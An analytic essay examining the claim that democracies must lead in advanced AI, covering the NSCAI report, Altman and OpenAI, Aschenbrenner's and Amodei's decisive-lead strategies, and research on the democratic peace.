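# The argument that democracies must lead in advanced AI for a stable world order

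## What the argument claims: the 2021 commission report and Sam Altman's op-ed

Since 2021, American officials and the heads of AI companies have argued in various forms that democracies must lead in advanced AI. In outline, the argument has three steps. Advanced AI will bring great economic and military power. Whoever leads in it will therefore shape the world order, meaning the rules, the alliances and the technology that other countries depend on. Democracies will use that position better than autocracies would, so they should make sure they get it.

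The first two steps concern power and apply to any leader, good or bad. Only the third is about democracy, and it depends heavily on what "better" means. A better order could be one in which more people are free, the United States stays strong, or there are fewer wars. Achieving one of these doesn't guarantee the others, since a free country can start wars and a dominant country can keep the peace without making anyone freer. People who make the argument tend to want all three, but they seldom explain how one leads to another.

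In 2021 the worry was mostly about software that recognises faces, steers drones or spreads disinformation. Recent writers are concerned with much more capable AI. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses "powerful AI" for systems that outperform Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can run as millions of copies. "Superintelligence" means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The more capable AI is expected to become, the more it matters who has it first, and the versions of the argument by Amodei and by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, centre on military advantage.

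The main rivals are the United States and China. In early 2025, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in Brunswick Review's *A Race for the World* that no other country can build AI at scale. He said this requires chips, data and energy, and that China has plenty of data and energy. He estimated the American lead at between six months and three years, a wide range for an estimate so important to the argument. By the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 had reached frontier-level performance, and anyone could download it.

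Chips are the input that the United States and its allies can most easily withhold. Export controls legally limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to rival countries, above all China. Training and running large models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, so a country that can buy neither the chips nor the equipment has to use fewer or worse chips. Washington has repeatedly tightened its controls, and The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* describes officials trying to close a loophole that let Chinese firms obtain processors through overseas subsidiaries.

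### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defence act for 2019. According to NSCAI's *Preface*, its job was to recommend how the country should develop AI to meet its security and defence needs. Congress asked about competitiveness, technological advantage and the risks of military use, but not about what would make the world freer. Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 commissioners. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who has since co-written a paper on deterrence in AI, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. Defense One (2021) noted that Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business all had people on the commission. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft replied that the commission had consulted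 academics and civil society, and that he had abstained from the recommendations on government relations with the private sector.

The final report was published on 1 March 2021 and runs to 756 pages, according to The War Zone's *U.S. ‘Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete’ With China On AI* (2021). NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* says that America's technological predominance, the backbone of its economic and military strength, is under threat for the first time since the Second World War. It also says that China could take the lead in AI within a decade.

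NSCAI's commissioners argue in *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* that China's researchers, start-ups and telecoms firms would not concern them on security grounds if the country were not governed by a single-party authoritarian regime that threatens American interests. The commissioners do not separate the type of regime from the threat to American interests. A democratic rival that overtook the United States would not be authoritarian, but it would still take what the same chapter calls "the mantle of world leadership", which the commissioners plainly want their own country to keep.

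In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work call the contest "a values competition", meaning that the two countries offer rival models of what AI is for. China uses it for surveillance and repression at home and, increasingly, abroad. The American model they want would build privacy into technical standards and set democratic norms for how governments may use AI. Much of the contest is over who supplies third countries with cameras and networks. NSCAI's *A Favorable International Technology Order* notes that Chinese firms had supplied surveillance and "smart city" systems to hundreds of cities. A government that buys such a system gains a means of controlling its citizens, and Beijing gains leverage over that government. This is the report's most concrete link between technological leadership and freedom, and it does not depend on superintelligence.

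The remedy in that chapter is an Emerging Technology Coalition of allies and partners. Its members would agree on standards, do research together, share data, coordinate export controls and investment screening, and act jointly against censorship and the abuse of surveillance. They would also launch an International Digital Democracy Initiative to coordinate their foreign aid so that other countries could afford digital systems compatible with privacy and human rights. The aid is meant to give governments an alternative to Chinese infrastructure, which would do more to win over governments that want a cheap network than those that want the infrastructure for surveillance.

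The commissioners closely tie freedom to power. They divide the authoritarian challenge into five elements. Two concern freedom, with autocrats using digital tools to tighten control and democratic governments drifting towards the same practices. The other three are the market share of Western firms, China's leverage over its customers, and the cohesion of the democratic allies. War between states is not among the five, although a footnote mentions trouble for American forces where allies run incompatible systems. The commissioners discuss chips only in terms of power. Schmidt and Work point out that a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, makes the vast majority of the most advanced chips, and the commissioners want the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China.

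NSCAI makes a different argument about peace in another chapter, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. The commissioners warn that unchecked global use of AI-enabled weapons could escalate conflicts that nobody intended. But they oppose a global ban, partly because promises from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones", a phrase quoted in Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. They propose that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia and China to do the same. They concede that nobody could verify such commitments, but think the pledges could still help. They compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does the worse thing because it cannot trust the other. A state may automate its nuclear command largely because it suspects its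 rival of doing so, and it has less reason to take that risk if it gains some confidence that the rival is holding back.

The commissioners also want two channels to China. The first would be a security dialogue on AI and crisis stability, like the one the United States already had with Russia. China had resisted American attempts to set one up for nearly a decade, though the commissioners saw signs of new interest. The second would be a regular high-level dialogue on science and technology, where the two countries could air complaints and cooperate on problems such as climate change and disaster relief. The commissioners want "targeted disentanglement" of research and trade in sensitive sectors, not a complete break.

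None of these measures requires democracies to be ahead. They rely on reassurance between armed rivals, which could work equally well or badly between two autocracies. The type of government matters only when the commissioners discuss weapons testing. They trust the Pentagon's procedures, see little evidence that competitors have anything as rigorous, and conclude that the United States must lead the work on weapons safety. They may well be right, but their reasoning depends on the quality of the procedures, so it would not support leadership by a democracy that tested its weapons carelessly.

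The commissioners also recognise that AI in democratic hands can endanger democracy. Schmidt and Work write that technology can fuel extremism at home as well as strengthen authoritarianism abroad, and that nobody should take for granted that future trends will favour democracy. NSCAI's *Upholding Democratic Values* is about the American government's own use of AI. The commissioners warn that analysts can combine scattered records into a detailed picture of one person's life, that private companies hold much of the data and it is unclear when officials may have it, and that facial recognition may be developing faster than the rules for its use. They ask for more transparency, stronger oversight and ways for people to challenge decisions that AI helped to make. They say they are confident the American system can adapt, but they offer this as a conviction. The third step of the argument depends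 on it, because if a democracy slid into surveillance while winning the race, its lead would not serve the democratic model.

### Altman's two futures

Three years later Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the case to a much wider public in a Washington Post op-ed, "Who will control the future of AI?", published on 25 July 2024. As Ma (2024) reports in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, Altman describes two futures and writes that "there is no third option". In one, the United States and its allies advance a global AI that spreads the technology's benefits and opens access to it. In the other, authoritarian states and movements with different values use AI to entrench and expand their power.

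Each of Altman's two futures pairs a type of leader with a way of behaving. But either democracies or autocracies could lead, and either could share the gains or keep them. He discusses only two of these four cases. The most important omission is a democratic leader that hoards the technology or uses it to bully others, because he advises giving that leader the strongest position possible. He also leaves out a world with no clear leader. He partly addresses this by saying that authoritarian governments will spend enormous sums to catch up and then overtake, which makes parity look fragile but not impossible.

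According to the passages in Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), Altman argues that authoritarian regimes that led in AI would keep its benefits in science, health and education to themselves to hold on to power. They would also spy on their own citizens in new ways, force American and other companies to hand over user data, and build "next-generation cyberweapons to use against other countries". He cites China's plan to lead in AI by 2030 and Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner in AI will rule the world.

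To prevent this, Altman wants an American-led coalition and four steps:

- **Security.** Companies and government should protect data centres and, above all, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because a thief who copies the weights has the model.
- **Infrastructure.** The country needs far more data centres and power plants. Altman compares them to the early broadband cables that, in his telling, kept America at the centre of the digital revolution.
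- **Commercial diplomacy.** Washington should make clear how it will apply export controls and foreign investment rules, including which chips, training data and code may sit in data centres abroad.
- **Global norms.** The world needs new institutions for AI, perhaps on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names.

The two models in the last step would have different effects. The IAEA inspects what states do, and its members included rivals from its start in 1957, among them the Soviet Union. The American government created ICANN in 1998, and it spread a common technical system that Americans had built. An AI agency modeled on the IAEA would restrain the leader along with everyone else, while one modeled on ICANN would mainly extend the leader's standards, which fits the rest of the op-ed more easily. GZERO Media's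 *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* said that the argument was not new but that the policy proposals were more detailed than before.

Altman nearly equates freedom with American power in the op-ed. He even says that one produces the other, since democratic AI is ahead because the American political system "has empowered U.S. companies, entrepreneurs, and academics" to innovate. If so, a free society should keep its lead more or less naturally, which is hard to reconcile with the alarm in the rest of the piece. eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China’s AI Rise ‘Remarkable’* (2026) reported that by February 2026 Altman was calling the progress of Chinese technology companies "remarkable" and placing some of them "near the frontier". The op-ed gives much less attention to peace. Altman mainly addresses it when discussing cyberweapons, and he does not explain why a coalition with the advantage would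 refrain from building its own.

### What OpenAI has meant by "democratic AI" since 2025

In May 2025, Altman told the Senate that an American-led AI based on freedom and transparency must prevail "over an authoritarian one" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He also said that "we want the whole world on the US stack", from chips to services like ChatGPT. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI is wrapping itself in the American flag to sell democratic AI* criticizes that statement.

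That same week, OpenAI (2025) defined democratic AI as AI that protects "long-standing democratic principles". The definition came with the launch of OpenAI for Countries, a programme to build data centres abroad in coordination with the US government. Its examples of these principles did not include elections. They were people's freedom to decide how they use AI, safeguards against governments using AI to increase their control, and open competition between companies. A separate paper on the programme's security lists three guiding principles, in this order: extending "our technology leadership", building a coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI", and keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America.

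The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies without political parties. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a one-gigawatt cluster of computers in Abu Dhabi and called the initiative "rooted in democratic values". The deal can be defended on the commission's grounds, since the Emirates might otherwise build with Chinese firms, and American firms can attach conditions. That defence is about keeping a country from aligning with China, and it gives no reason to expect the Emirates to become freer. It also shows how far "democratic" had come to mean "on the American side". The Next Web points out that the friendly states to which Altman wants to export American AI are also potential customers for OpenAI. This does not make his argument false, but it is a reason to ask for evidence beyond the company's word.

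In 2026 the emphasis shifted, and Altman and OpenAI presented democracy mostly as a check on AI companies, including OpenAI. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, again describes two futures, but the danger is that "a small handful of companies" will control superintelligence, and the alternative is that people hold power in a decentralised way. It does not mention China or authoritarian governments. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) gave democracies an "essential role" in spreading opportunity and reducing risk, wanted the United States to take a leading part in setting international standards, and suggested that policymakers consider international governance bodies. Axios reported that in the summer Altman was talking to the White House about tools for slowing AI development if necessary, with governments making the decision through democratic processes.

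Altman still wants America to lead but objects to only Americans benefiting, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a condensed Chinese account of his October interview with Politico. He also doubts that restricting hardware can settle the rivalry in the long run, since model weights can be sent over a network. In November, Lehane's *2028* (2026) compared the coming presidential election to that of 1932, when autocratic movements were gaining ground abroad amid economic turmoil. Lehane worries that democracies may fail their own citizens, which a lead over China would do little to prevent.

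OpenAI's staff came closest to discussing peace between states in an early 2026 newsletter that opened with Achiam's *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*. Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, wrote there that states which absorb AI well could gain a decisive advantage, and that experts disagree so widely about the pace of progress that governments may miscalculate. She worried in particular about the gap between what AI can already do and what armies and ministries do with it. If one state closes that gap quickly, the balance of power can shift before others have planned for it, and this reasoning applies whether or not that state is a democracy.

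## The case for a decisive lead: Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei think the sudden shift in power that worried Baker could well happen, and they want it to favor democracies. A decisive lead is an advantage in AI large enough for its holder to defeat any rival or dictate terms to it. Aschenbrenner and Amodei's claim is much stronger than that of NSCAI's commissioners, who expected to keep negotiating with a well-armed China.

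### Aschenbrenner: a century of military progress in under a decade

Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on keeping very capable AI under human control. In June 2024, after leaving, he published a series of essays on the arrival of superintelligence, with a chapter on the rivalry with China. He argues that once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, they can improve their successors, and progress speeds up into an "intelligence explosion". Whoever controls the resulting AI would have billions of automated scientists and engineers, and could set them to work on weapons. Aschenbrenner expects them to make a century of military progress in under ten years. An army might go from horses and rifles to modern tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic aircraft and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and to stealth and precision weapons soon after.

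Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a large technological lead means in battle. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers, although attacking an entrenched army normally takes three to five times as many troops. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, made up of unremarkable advances such as guided munitions and better sensors and tank sights.

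He then says that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. At a century of progress per decade, a lead of two or three years is worth 20 or 30 years of progress, which fits his claim, but a one-year lead is worth only about ten, unless progress were faster still. He gives a different reason why a lead of a few months could be decisive. During an intelligence explosion, a few months might separate AI of roughly human ability from AI far beyond it, and the side with the better AI could cripple its rival's forces by hacking, even before building many new weapons. Over a longer period the leader would also outproduce everyone else, because robots could build factories that build more robots.

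Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks a couple of years' lead would let a state destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers. Millions of mouse-sized drones could cross the border undetected and sabotage the weapons. Factories could build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile. He cites Iran's 2024 attack on Israel as a precedent, when Israel and its allies stopped about 99% of some 300 drones and missiles. But 1% of 300 is three, and three nuclear warheads could destroy three cities, so the sensors and sabotage would have to eliminate most of the weapons before launch. Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow all this down. The Gulf War is good evidence of what a technological gap of decades does to a conventional army,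 but the claim that AI would open such a gap is a forecast.

Aschenbrenner also did not expect the United States to keep its lead by default. Chinese firms could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that Huawei's AI chip delivered a half to a third as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's. He thought electricity would limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and in ten years China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. He saw algorithms as America's best asset, and thought they might soon provide as much advantage as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But in his view, security at the AI companies was so poor that China could steal the algorithms or the weights of a finished model. His most urgent demand was therefore for better security at these companies.

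### Lock-in, treaties and the two-year lead

Past dictators have all depended on other people. Soldiers could refuse to fire, generals could mount a coup, and the secret police could never watch everyone. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to remove these limits. Robotic soldiers and police would obey a single leader perfectly, and AI would check each citizen for dissent, using near-perfect lie detectors. The regime might then make its rule permanent, an outcome known as lock-in. This possibility raises the stakes of losing the AI race, because people under an ordinary tyranny can at least hope to outlive it.

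Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he defends democracy for allowing experiments and correcting its mistakes rather than for having better values. Lock-in would end that correction, even if the people who imposed it meant well. He admits that anyone with superintelligence would be tempted to impose it, and he hopes that the American constitutional tradition would restrain them. He attributes peace to American economic and military superiority, not to any special restraint between democracies.

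Aschenbrenner argues against agreeing with China to slow AI development because either side would have too much to gain by cheating. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals after the 1980s negotiations, each kept thousands of warheads. Neither could have gained much by secretly building more, since the other could still have destroyed it. If both had given up all their warheads, the first to rebuild would have had a monopoly. He thinks an early treaty on superintelligence would resemble the second case. If a few months' lead is decisive, a government could gain that lead through a secret crash programme, and any government that understood AI well enough to fear it would also see this opportunity. Each would fear that the other had started such a programme.

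Aschenbrenner argues that a long lead would give researchers time to make AI safe. Suppose that, halfway through the intelligence explosion, they need six months to make sure they can control their systems. With a two-year lead, they could pause and still be 18 months ahead, but with a two-month lead they would fall four months behind, so they probably wouldn't pause. A long lead would also let them spend a large share of their computing power on safety research instead of on greater capability. This assumes the leader is willing to give up part of its lead, which it may not be.

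Once it is clear that the United States will win, Aschenbrenner would offer China and other adversaries a deal. America would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He would wait until then because a rival that still hopes to win has no reason to accept, but he would make the offer because a losing rival without one may attack while it can. His model is the nuclear bargain, backed by American military power, in which countries gave up the bomb and received help with civilian nuclear technology. But the nuclear non-proliferation treaty let the Soviet Union and China keep their weapons. Under Aschenbrenner's deal, America's main rival would have to accept inferiority and trust the promises of a state it could no longer resist.

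### Amodei's entente strategy

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mostly about the good that powerful AI could do. He expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty more or less by its nature, but he sees no such reason for it to favour democracy or peace. Both sides in a conflict can use AI, and it will probably be good at propaganda and surveillance, the tools autocrats most want. He does not think growing wealth will ensure democracy or peace either. Development has tended to bring both, but the link is loose, and American policymakers who expected trade to liberalise China were wrong. He concludes that people who want AI to favour democracy will have to fight for it.

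Amodei's plan is the "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one. It would secure its own supply chain, build up its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would then use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share of AI's benefits (the "carrot") to a growing group of countries that support its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1950s programme offering civilian nuclear technology to other countries. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become more isolated. Eventually even the coalition's worst adversaries would be better off giving up the competition and taking the benefits than facing a stronger enemy.

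If this worked, Amodei thinks the result might be an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union broke up that year, and many people in the West thought liberal democracy had won for good. Amodei hopes that democracies could turn a temporary lead in AI into a lasting one, and that this time the victory would hold.

He also thinks that AI might start to favour democracy inside other countries, provided that democracies control the best of it. Democracies could offer news and AI services that autocracies lack the technical means to block. Repressive governments survive partly because discontented people keep quiet, not knowing how many others feel the same. Srđa Popović, who helped to bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, has written about how to overcome this silence, and Amodei imagines a superhumanly skilled AI version of Popović in everyone's pocket. He adds that better health and education should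 weaken support for authoritarian leaders. He expects a long fight and doesn't promise that democracy will win. The argument's weak point is that a government can punish people for using a service it cannot block, and on his own account AI surveillance would make those people much easier to find.

In a footnote, Amodei says that a forthcoming paper from RAND, the American policy research institute, is titled "entente strategy" and sets out roughly the same plan. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, attributes the name to both RAND and Amodei. But RAND does not appear to have published a paper under that title, and its researchers' work since then takes several different approaches, so for now the case for the entente strategy rests on Amodei's own reasoning. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, offer six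 archetypal strategies. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, expressly decline to offer a plan for winning the race, and want the United States to concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes.

### The restatements of 2026

*The Adolescence of Technology*, which Amodei published in January 2026, is much darker than his 2024 writing on the subject and takes up an objection he had not addressed then. The objection is that no one may need to lead, because rival states with comparable AI would hold one another in check, using drones against drones and cyberdefence against cyberattack. Amodei replies that this balance may not last, because each generation of AI helps to build the next, and whoever is ahead when AI can do this on its own may pull further ahead. Even if the balance did last, he argues, the world could split into blocs like those in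 George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which could not conquer one another but could each repress their own people, who would have no powerful AI with which to resist.

This second reply changes the aim of the strategy, because a balance of power could guard against conquest but would do nothing for people already living under an autocracy. Amodei wants the coalition to be strong enough to contain autocracies and limit what they do with AI at home. He also wants an international taboo that treats some uses of AI for mass surveillance and propaganda as crimes against humanity. He goes further and suggests that autocracy may be unacceptable once powerful AI exists, just as feudalism became unworkable with the industrial revolution.

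Amodei is more tentative than Aschenbrenner about whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. Powerful AI might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. It might also let one country take over another through surveillance and propaganda, without any clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. And a democracy might hesitate to use nuclear weapons against a swarm of drones. Amodei grants that deterrence may survive all this but thinks too much is at stake to count on it.

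The two men also disagree about chips. Aschenbrenner thought China could make or buy enough of them. Amodei considers chips and chipmaking tools the greatest single bottleneck, and thinks withholding them from China may be the most important thing democracies can do. He expects this to hold China back for only a few years, since it will eventually make its own. But powerful AI may arrive in those years, and the delay would give democracies a buffer they could use to build it more carefully.

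In *Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, published in May, Anthropic (2026) estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and thought that prompt action might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It cited an analysis of company plans which found that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. According to another estimate it cited, America would have roughly 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. Anthropic said Chinese companies had kept up despite this disadvantage by smuggling chips, renting them in foreign data centres, and using "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

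In the first of Anthropic's scenarios for 2028, the United States closes these gaps. Its models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China doesn't match American companies' 2028 releases until 2029 or 2030. The lead deters aggression, attracts allies, and gives Washington leverage over Beijing on AI safety and trade. In the second scenario, the gaps stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China compensates by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces, and by selling cheap models and data centres to poorer countries.

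The gap in the bad scenario is about as wide as the one Anthropic saw in May 2026, so in that respect the scenario extends the present by two years. By the summer the Chinese model Kimi K3 had reached the frontier, which looks more like the second scenario than the first. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since its proposals would hold back its Chinese competitors. The computing figures are still informative because they come from the companies' own production plans. But they measure chips, and the small gap between the models shows that a lead in chips has so far corresponded only loosely to a lead in AI.

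Anthropic's staff make the same argument about safety that Aschenbrenner made. In a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate. They add that Chinese companies are more careless. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety test results as of the previous year, and one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. They favour safety talks with Chinese experts, and think these would go best while America is well ahead. They also object to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, whereas they expect a continuing contest for advantage. That expectation is hard to reconcile with Amodei's idea of an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand.

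Amodei restated the claim about military power in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that a country could have 100 million AI "geniuses" and assign 10 million each to strategy, drone production, weapons research, and other tasks. A country three years behind might resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. This gap is far wider than the one in the Gulf War, and he gives no calculation for it.

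Members of Amodei's proposed coalition would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their rules on AI's risks, defend one another, and spread the economic benefits, for instance by approving new drugs jointly. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. The coalition would begin with democracies and gradually admit less natural partners willing to meet its standards, and each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. Amodei would like the whole world to join, but he says that if some regimes stay committed to repression, the coalition should "contain and outcompete" them.

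In 2024, Amodei proposed sharing the benefits of AI with countries that supported the promotion of democracy, but by June 2026 a country could earn a share by meeting standards of conduct. He now says that the most powerful countries should be democracies, "or at least" that there should be strong protections against repression with AI. Under that wording, a monarchy with good safeguards might qualify, while an elected government that used AI to watch its opponents might not. This fits his growing concern about abuses by democratic governments. His case for a lead has also come to include safety. In 2024 he wanted the entente in order to protect democracies and spread freedom, and only later did he argue for using a lead to allow time for caution.

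### Where the two authors differ

Both men want a lead long enough to allow some caution, but they would use it differently. Aschenbrenner would save it for a few critical months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, and would impose safety rules on other countries after America had won. Amodei wants binding rules at home now, with independent testers examining the most capable models and the government able to block a dangerous one, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Neither believes China would agree to stop developing advanced AI. Amodei says there is no meaningful way to enforce such an agreement, though he still wants to start building international norms before anyone wins.

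Their offers to other countries differ in timing and conditions. Aschenbrenner would make his to adversaries once they have no hope of winning. Amodei's coalition would recruit from the start, and each new member would increase the disadvantages of staying outside. A government that joined would have to give up AI-powered repression, whereas Aschenbrenner asks only for safety and limits on the technology's spread.

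Aschenbrenner and Amodei disagree most sharply over what happens to the regimes that lose. Aschenbrenner would promise to leave them alone. If the Communist Party used its share of the technology to entrench itself, that promise could leave more than a billion people in China under the permanent dictatorship he fears. Amodei is unwilling to accept that outcome. In 2024 he hoped that uncensored AI would help dissidents, and in January 2026 he wanted democracies to use their intelligence services "to disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". But the Communist Party has much less reason to accept a settlement from a coalition that is working to weaken its hold on power, and it might decide it is safer to keep racing.

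## Does the argument depend on democracies being more peaceful?

Whether the losing regimes stay autocratic also matters for peace. Democracies rarely or never go to war with one another, a finding political scientists call the democratic peace. Altman, Aschenbrenner, Amodei and NSCAI's commissioners make little or no use of this finding when they argue that the world would be more stable with democracies in the lead, and it would help their case less than one might expect.

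### A peace between pairs of states

Much of the reasoning comes from Immanuel Kant's 1795 essay "Perpetual Peace". Kant argued that citizens of a republic will hesitate to go to war because their consent is required and they will have to fight the war, pay for it and repair the damage. A monarch who treats the state as his property can go to war without giving up any of his luxuries. Kant also wanted a federation of free states and a right of foreigners to hospitality, which would encourage trade.

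Taken alone, the point about consent suggests that republics would avoid war with anyone. In *Kant, Liberal Legacies and Foreign Affairs* (1983), the American political scientist Michael Doyle found a narrower pattern: since the early nineteenth century, there had been no wars between two states with secure liberal constitutions, but many between liberal states and others. In La Vie des idées' interview *Liberalism between War and Peace*, Doyle says that pressures inside liberal states can produce both ideological wars and commercial wars to protect property. He writes in the Nobel Prize's *Liberal internationalism* that such states have "discovered liberal reasons for aggression".

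Researchers call the finding about pairs dyadic. The monadic claim is that democracies are more peaceful towards all states. Some scholars, notably R. J. Rummel, have defended it, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for the dyadic finding.

In 1993, Zeev Maoz and Bruce Russett tested two explanations for why democracies rarely fight each other. The first, based on norms, is that democratic politicians are used to compromise at home and expect it from another democracy, but fear that an autocracy would exploit it. The second, based on institutions, is that a democratic leader has to win over a legislature, a party and the public before going to war, and when both sides are this slow, diplomats have time to seek a settlement. Maoz and Russett examined pairs of states year by year from 1946 to 1986, allowing for wealth, alliances, shared borders and other influences. Both explanations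 fitted the data, but the one based on norms fitted more consistently.

Nobody can assign democracy to countries at random, so some other feature of democratic pairs might be keeping them at peace. Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, calculated that to explain the pattern, this feature would have to be 47 times as common among democratic pairs as among other pairs. If 1% of other pairs had it, 47% of democratic pairs would need to have it. A feature present in more than about 2% of other pairs could not explain the pattern, because 47 times that share is more than 100%.

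This method goes back to the dispute over whether smoking causes lung cancer. In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues pointed out that if smokers had nine times the risk of lung cancer, a gene that fully accounted for the difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. Imai and Lo conclude that the link between democracy and peace is at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer. Their result makes it very hard to attribute the pattern to some other factor, but it does not identify which part of democracy is responsible for the peace.

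### Disputes over the cause

In 2003, Sebastian Rosato criticized the explanations for peace between democracies. He argued that if democracies carried their norms abroad, they would not have fought so many colonial wars, and the United States would not have helped overthrow elected governments during the Cold War. He also doubted that the fear of losing office restrains democratic leaders, because only four in his data had lost a war. He thought the peace had existed mostly since 1945, in Western Europe and the Americas, and that American power had kept it.

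Slantchev, Alexandrova and Gartzke (2005), in *Probabilistic Causality, Selection Bias, and the Logic of the Democratic Peace*, reply that the theories describe tendencies, which a handful of counterexamples cannot refute. They also argue that finding only four losers is consistent with the theory, because leaders who expect voters to punish defeat will start only the wars they expect to win. Kinsella (2005), in *No Rest for the Democratic Peace*, objects that Rosato overlooks the theory's dyadic logic, which concerns pairs of democracies. That is a good answer on colonial wars, but a weaker one on Chile, whose president had been elected. Rosato (2005), in *Explaining the Democratic Peace*, did not think his critics had seriously damaged his case.

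Erik Gartzke, who had helped to answer Rosato, proposed a rival explanation in 2007, the "capitalist peace". He argued that rich economies gain little by seizing land, that open financial markets give states a way to show resolve without fighting, and that countries with similar interests have less to fight about. When he accounted for these factors, democracy no longer had a significant effect. Allan Dafoe replied in 2011 that the effect returned when he corrected problems in the statistical model. Peace may also come before democracy. In *Rethinking Kantian Peace*, Tir and Gibler describe research finding that countries demilitarise and become more democratic after they settle their borders.

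The evidence for the pattern is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any explanation of it. This matters for policy, and Chiba and Gartzke note that governments and international organisations have already based initiatives on the democratic peace. If Gartzke were right about capitalism, a coalition that promoted elections but excluded its rivals from trade and investment might make war more likely.

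### What a lead would change

Suppose there are ten powers, five of them democracies. They form 45 pairs, of which 10 are between democracies, 10 are between autocracies, and 25 are mixed. If one democracy gains a decisive lead in AI, these numbers stay the same. The United States and China remain a mixed pair, and Gartzke and Weisiger (2010) cite substantial evidence that mixed pairs are especially prone to disputes.

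If the lead helped four of the autocracies become democracies, 36 of the 45 pairs would be jointly democratic and the other 9 would be mixed, each including the one remaining autocracy. If that autocracy were China, the dyadic finding would give no reason to expect peace between it and the United States.

A lead could also help by protecting existing democracies. If an autocracy led in AI and turned three of the five democracies into autocracies, the number of democratic pairs would fall from 10 to 1. So the dyadic finding supports the argument only if the lead affects how many countries are democracies, by spreading or protecting democracy.

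Going from five democracies to nine may be dangerous. Ratner, in *Checking In On Democratic Peace*, discusses a study by the political scientists David Altman, Federico Rojas-de-Galarreta and Francisco Urdinez. According to The World (2021), they found that a pair of countries was less likely to go to war the higher its average level of democracy. Clear autocracies also seldom fought one another. But when both countries mixed democratic and autocratic features, their similarity did little to prevent war. A country becoming a democracy may spend years with such a mix.

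Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder argued in 1995 that countries moving towards democracy are more likely to go to war than stable democracies or stable autocracies. They later narrowed this to transitions that stall while institutions are still weak. Politicians in these countries have to compete for votes without strong parties, courts or a free press to hold them to account, and nationalism is an easy way to win popular support. One of their examples is Serbia under Milošević, who fell in 2000 after a decade of wars. Vipin Narang and Rebecca Nelson objected in 2009 that the statistical result for stalled transitions depended on the break-up of the Ottoman Empire. Even so, a stalled transition in a nuclear-armed China would be a serious danger, and Amodei does not discuss it.

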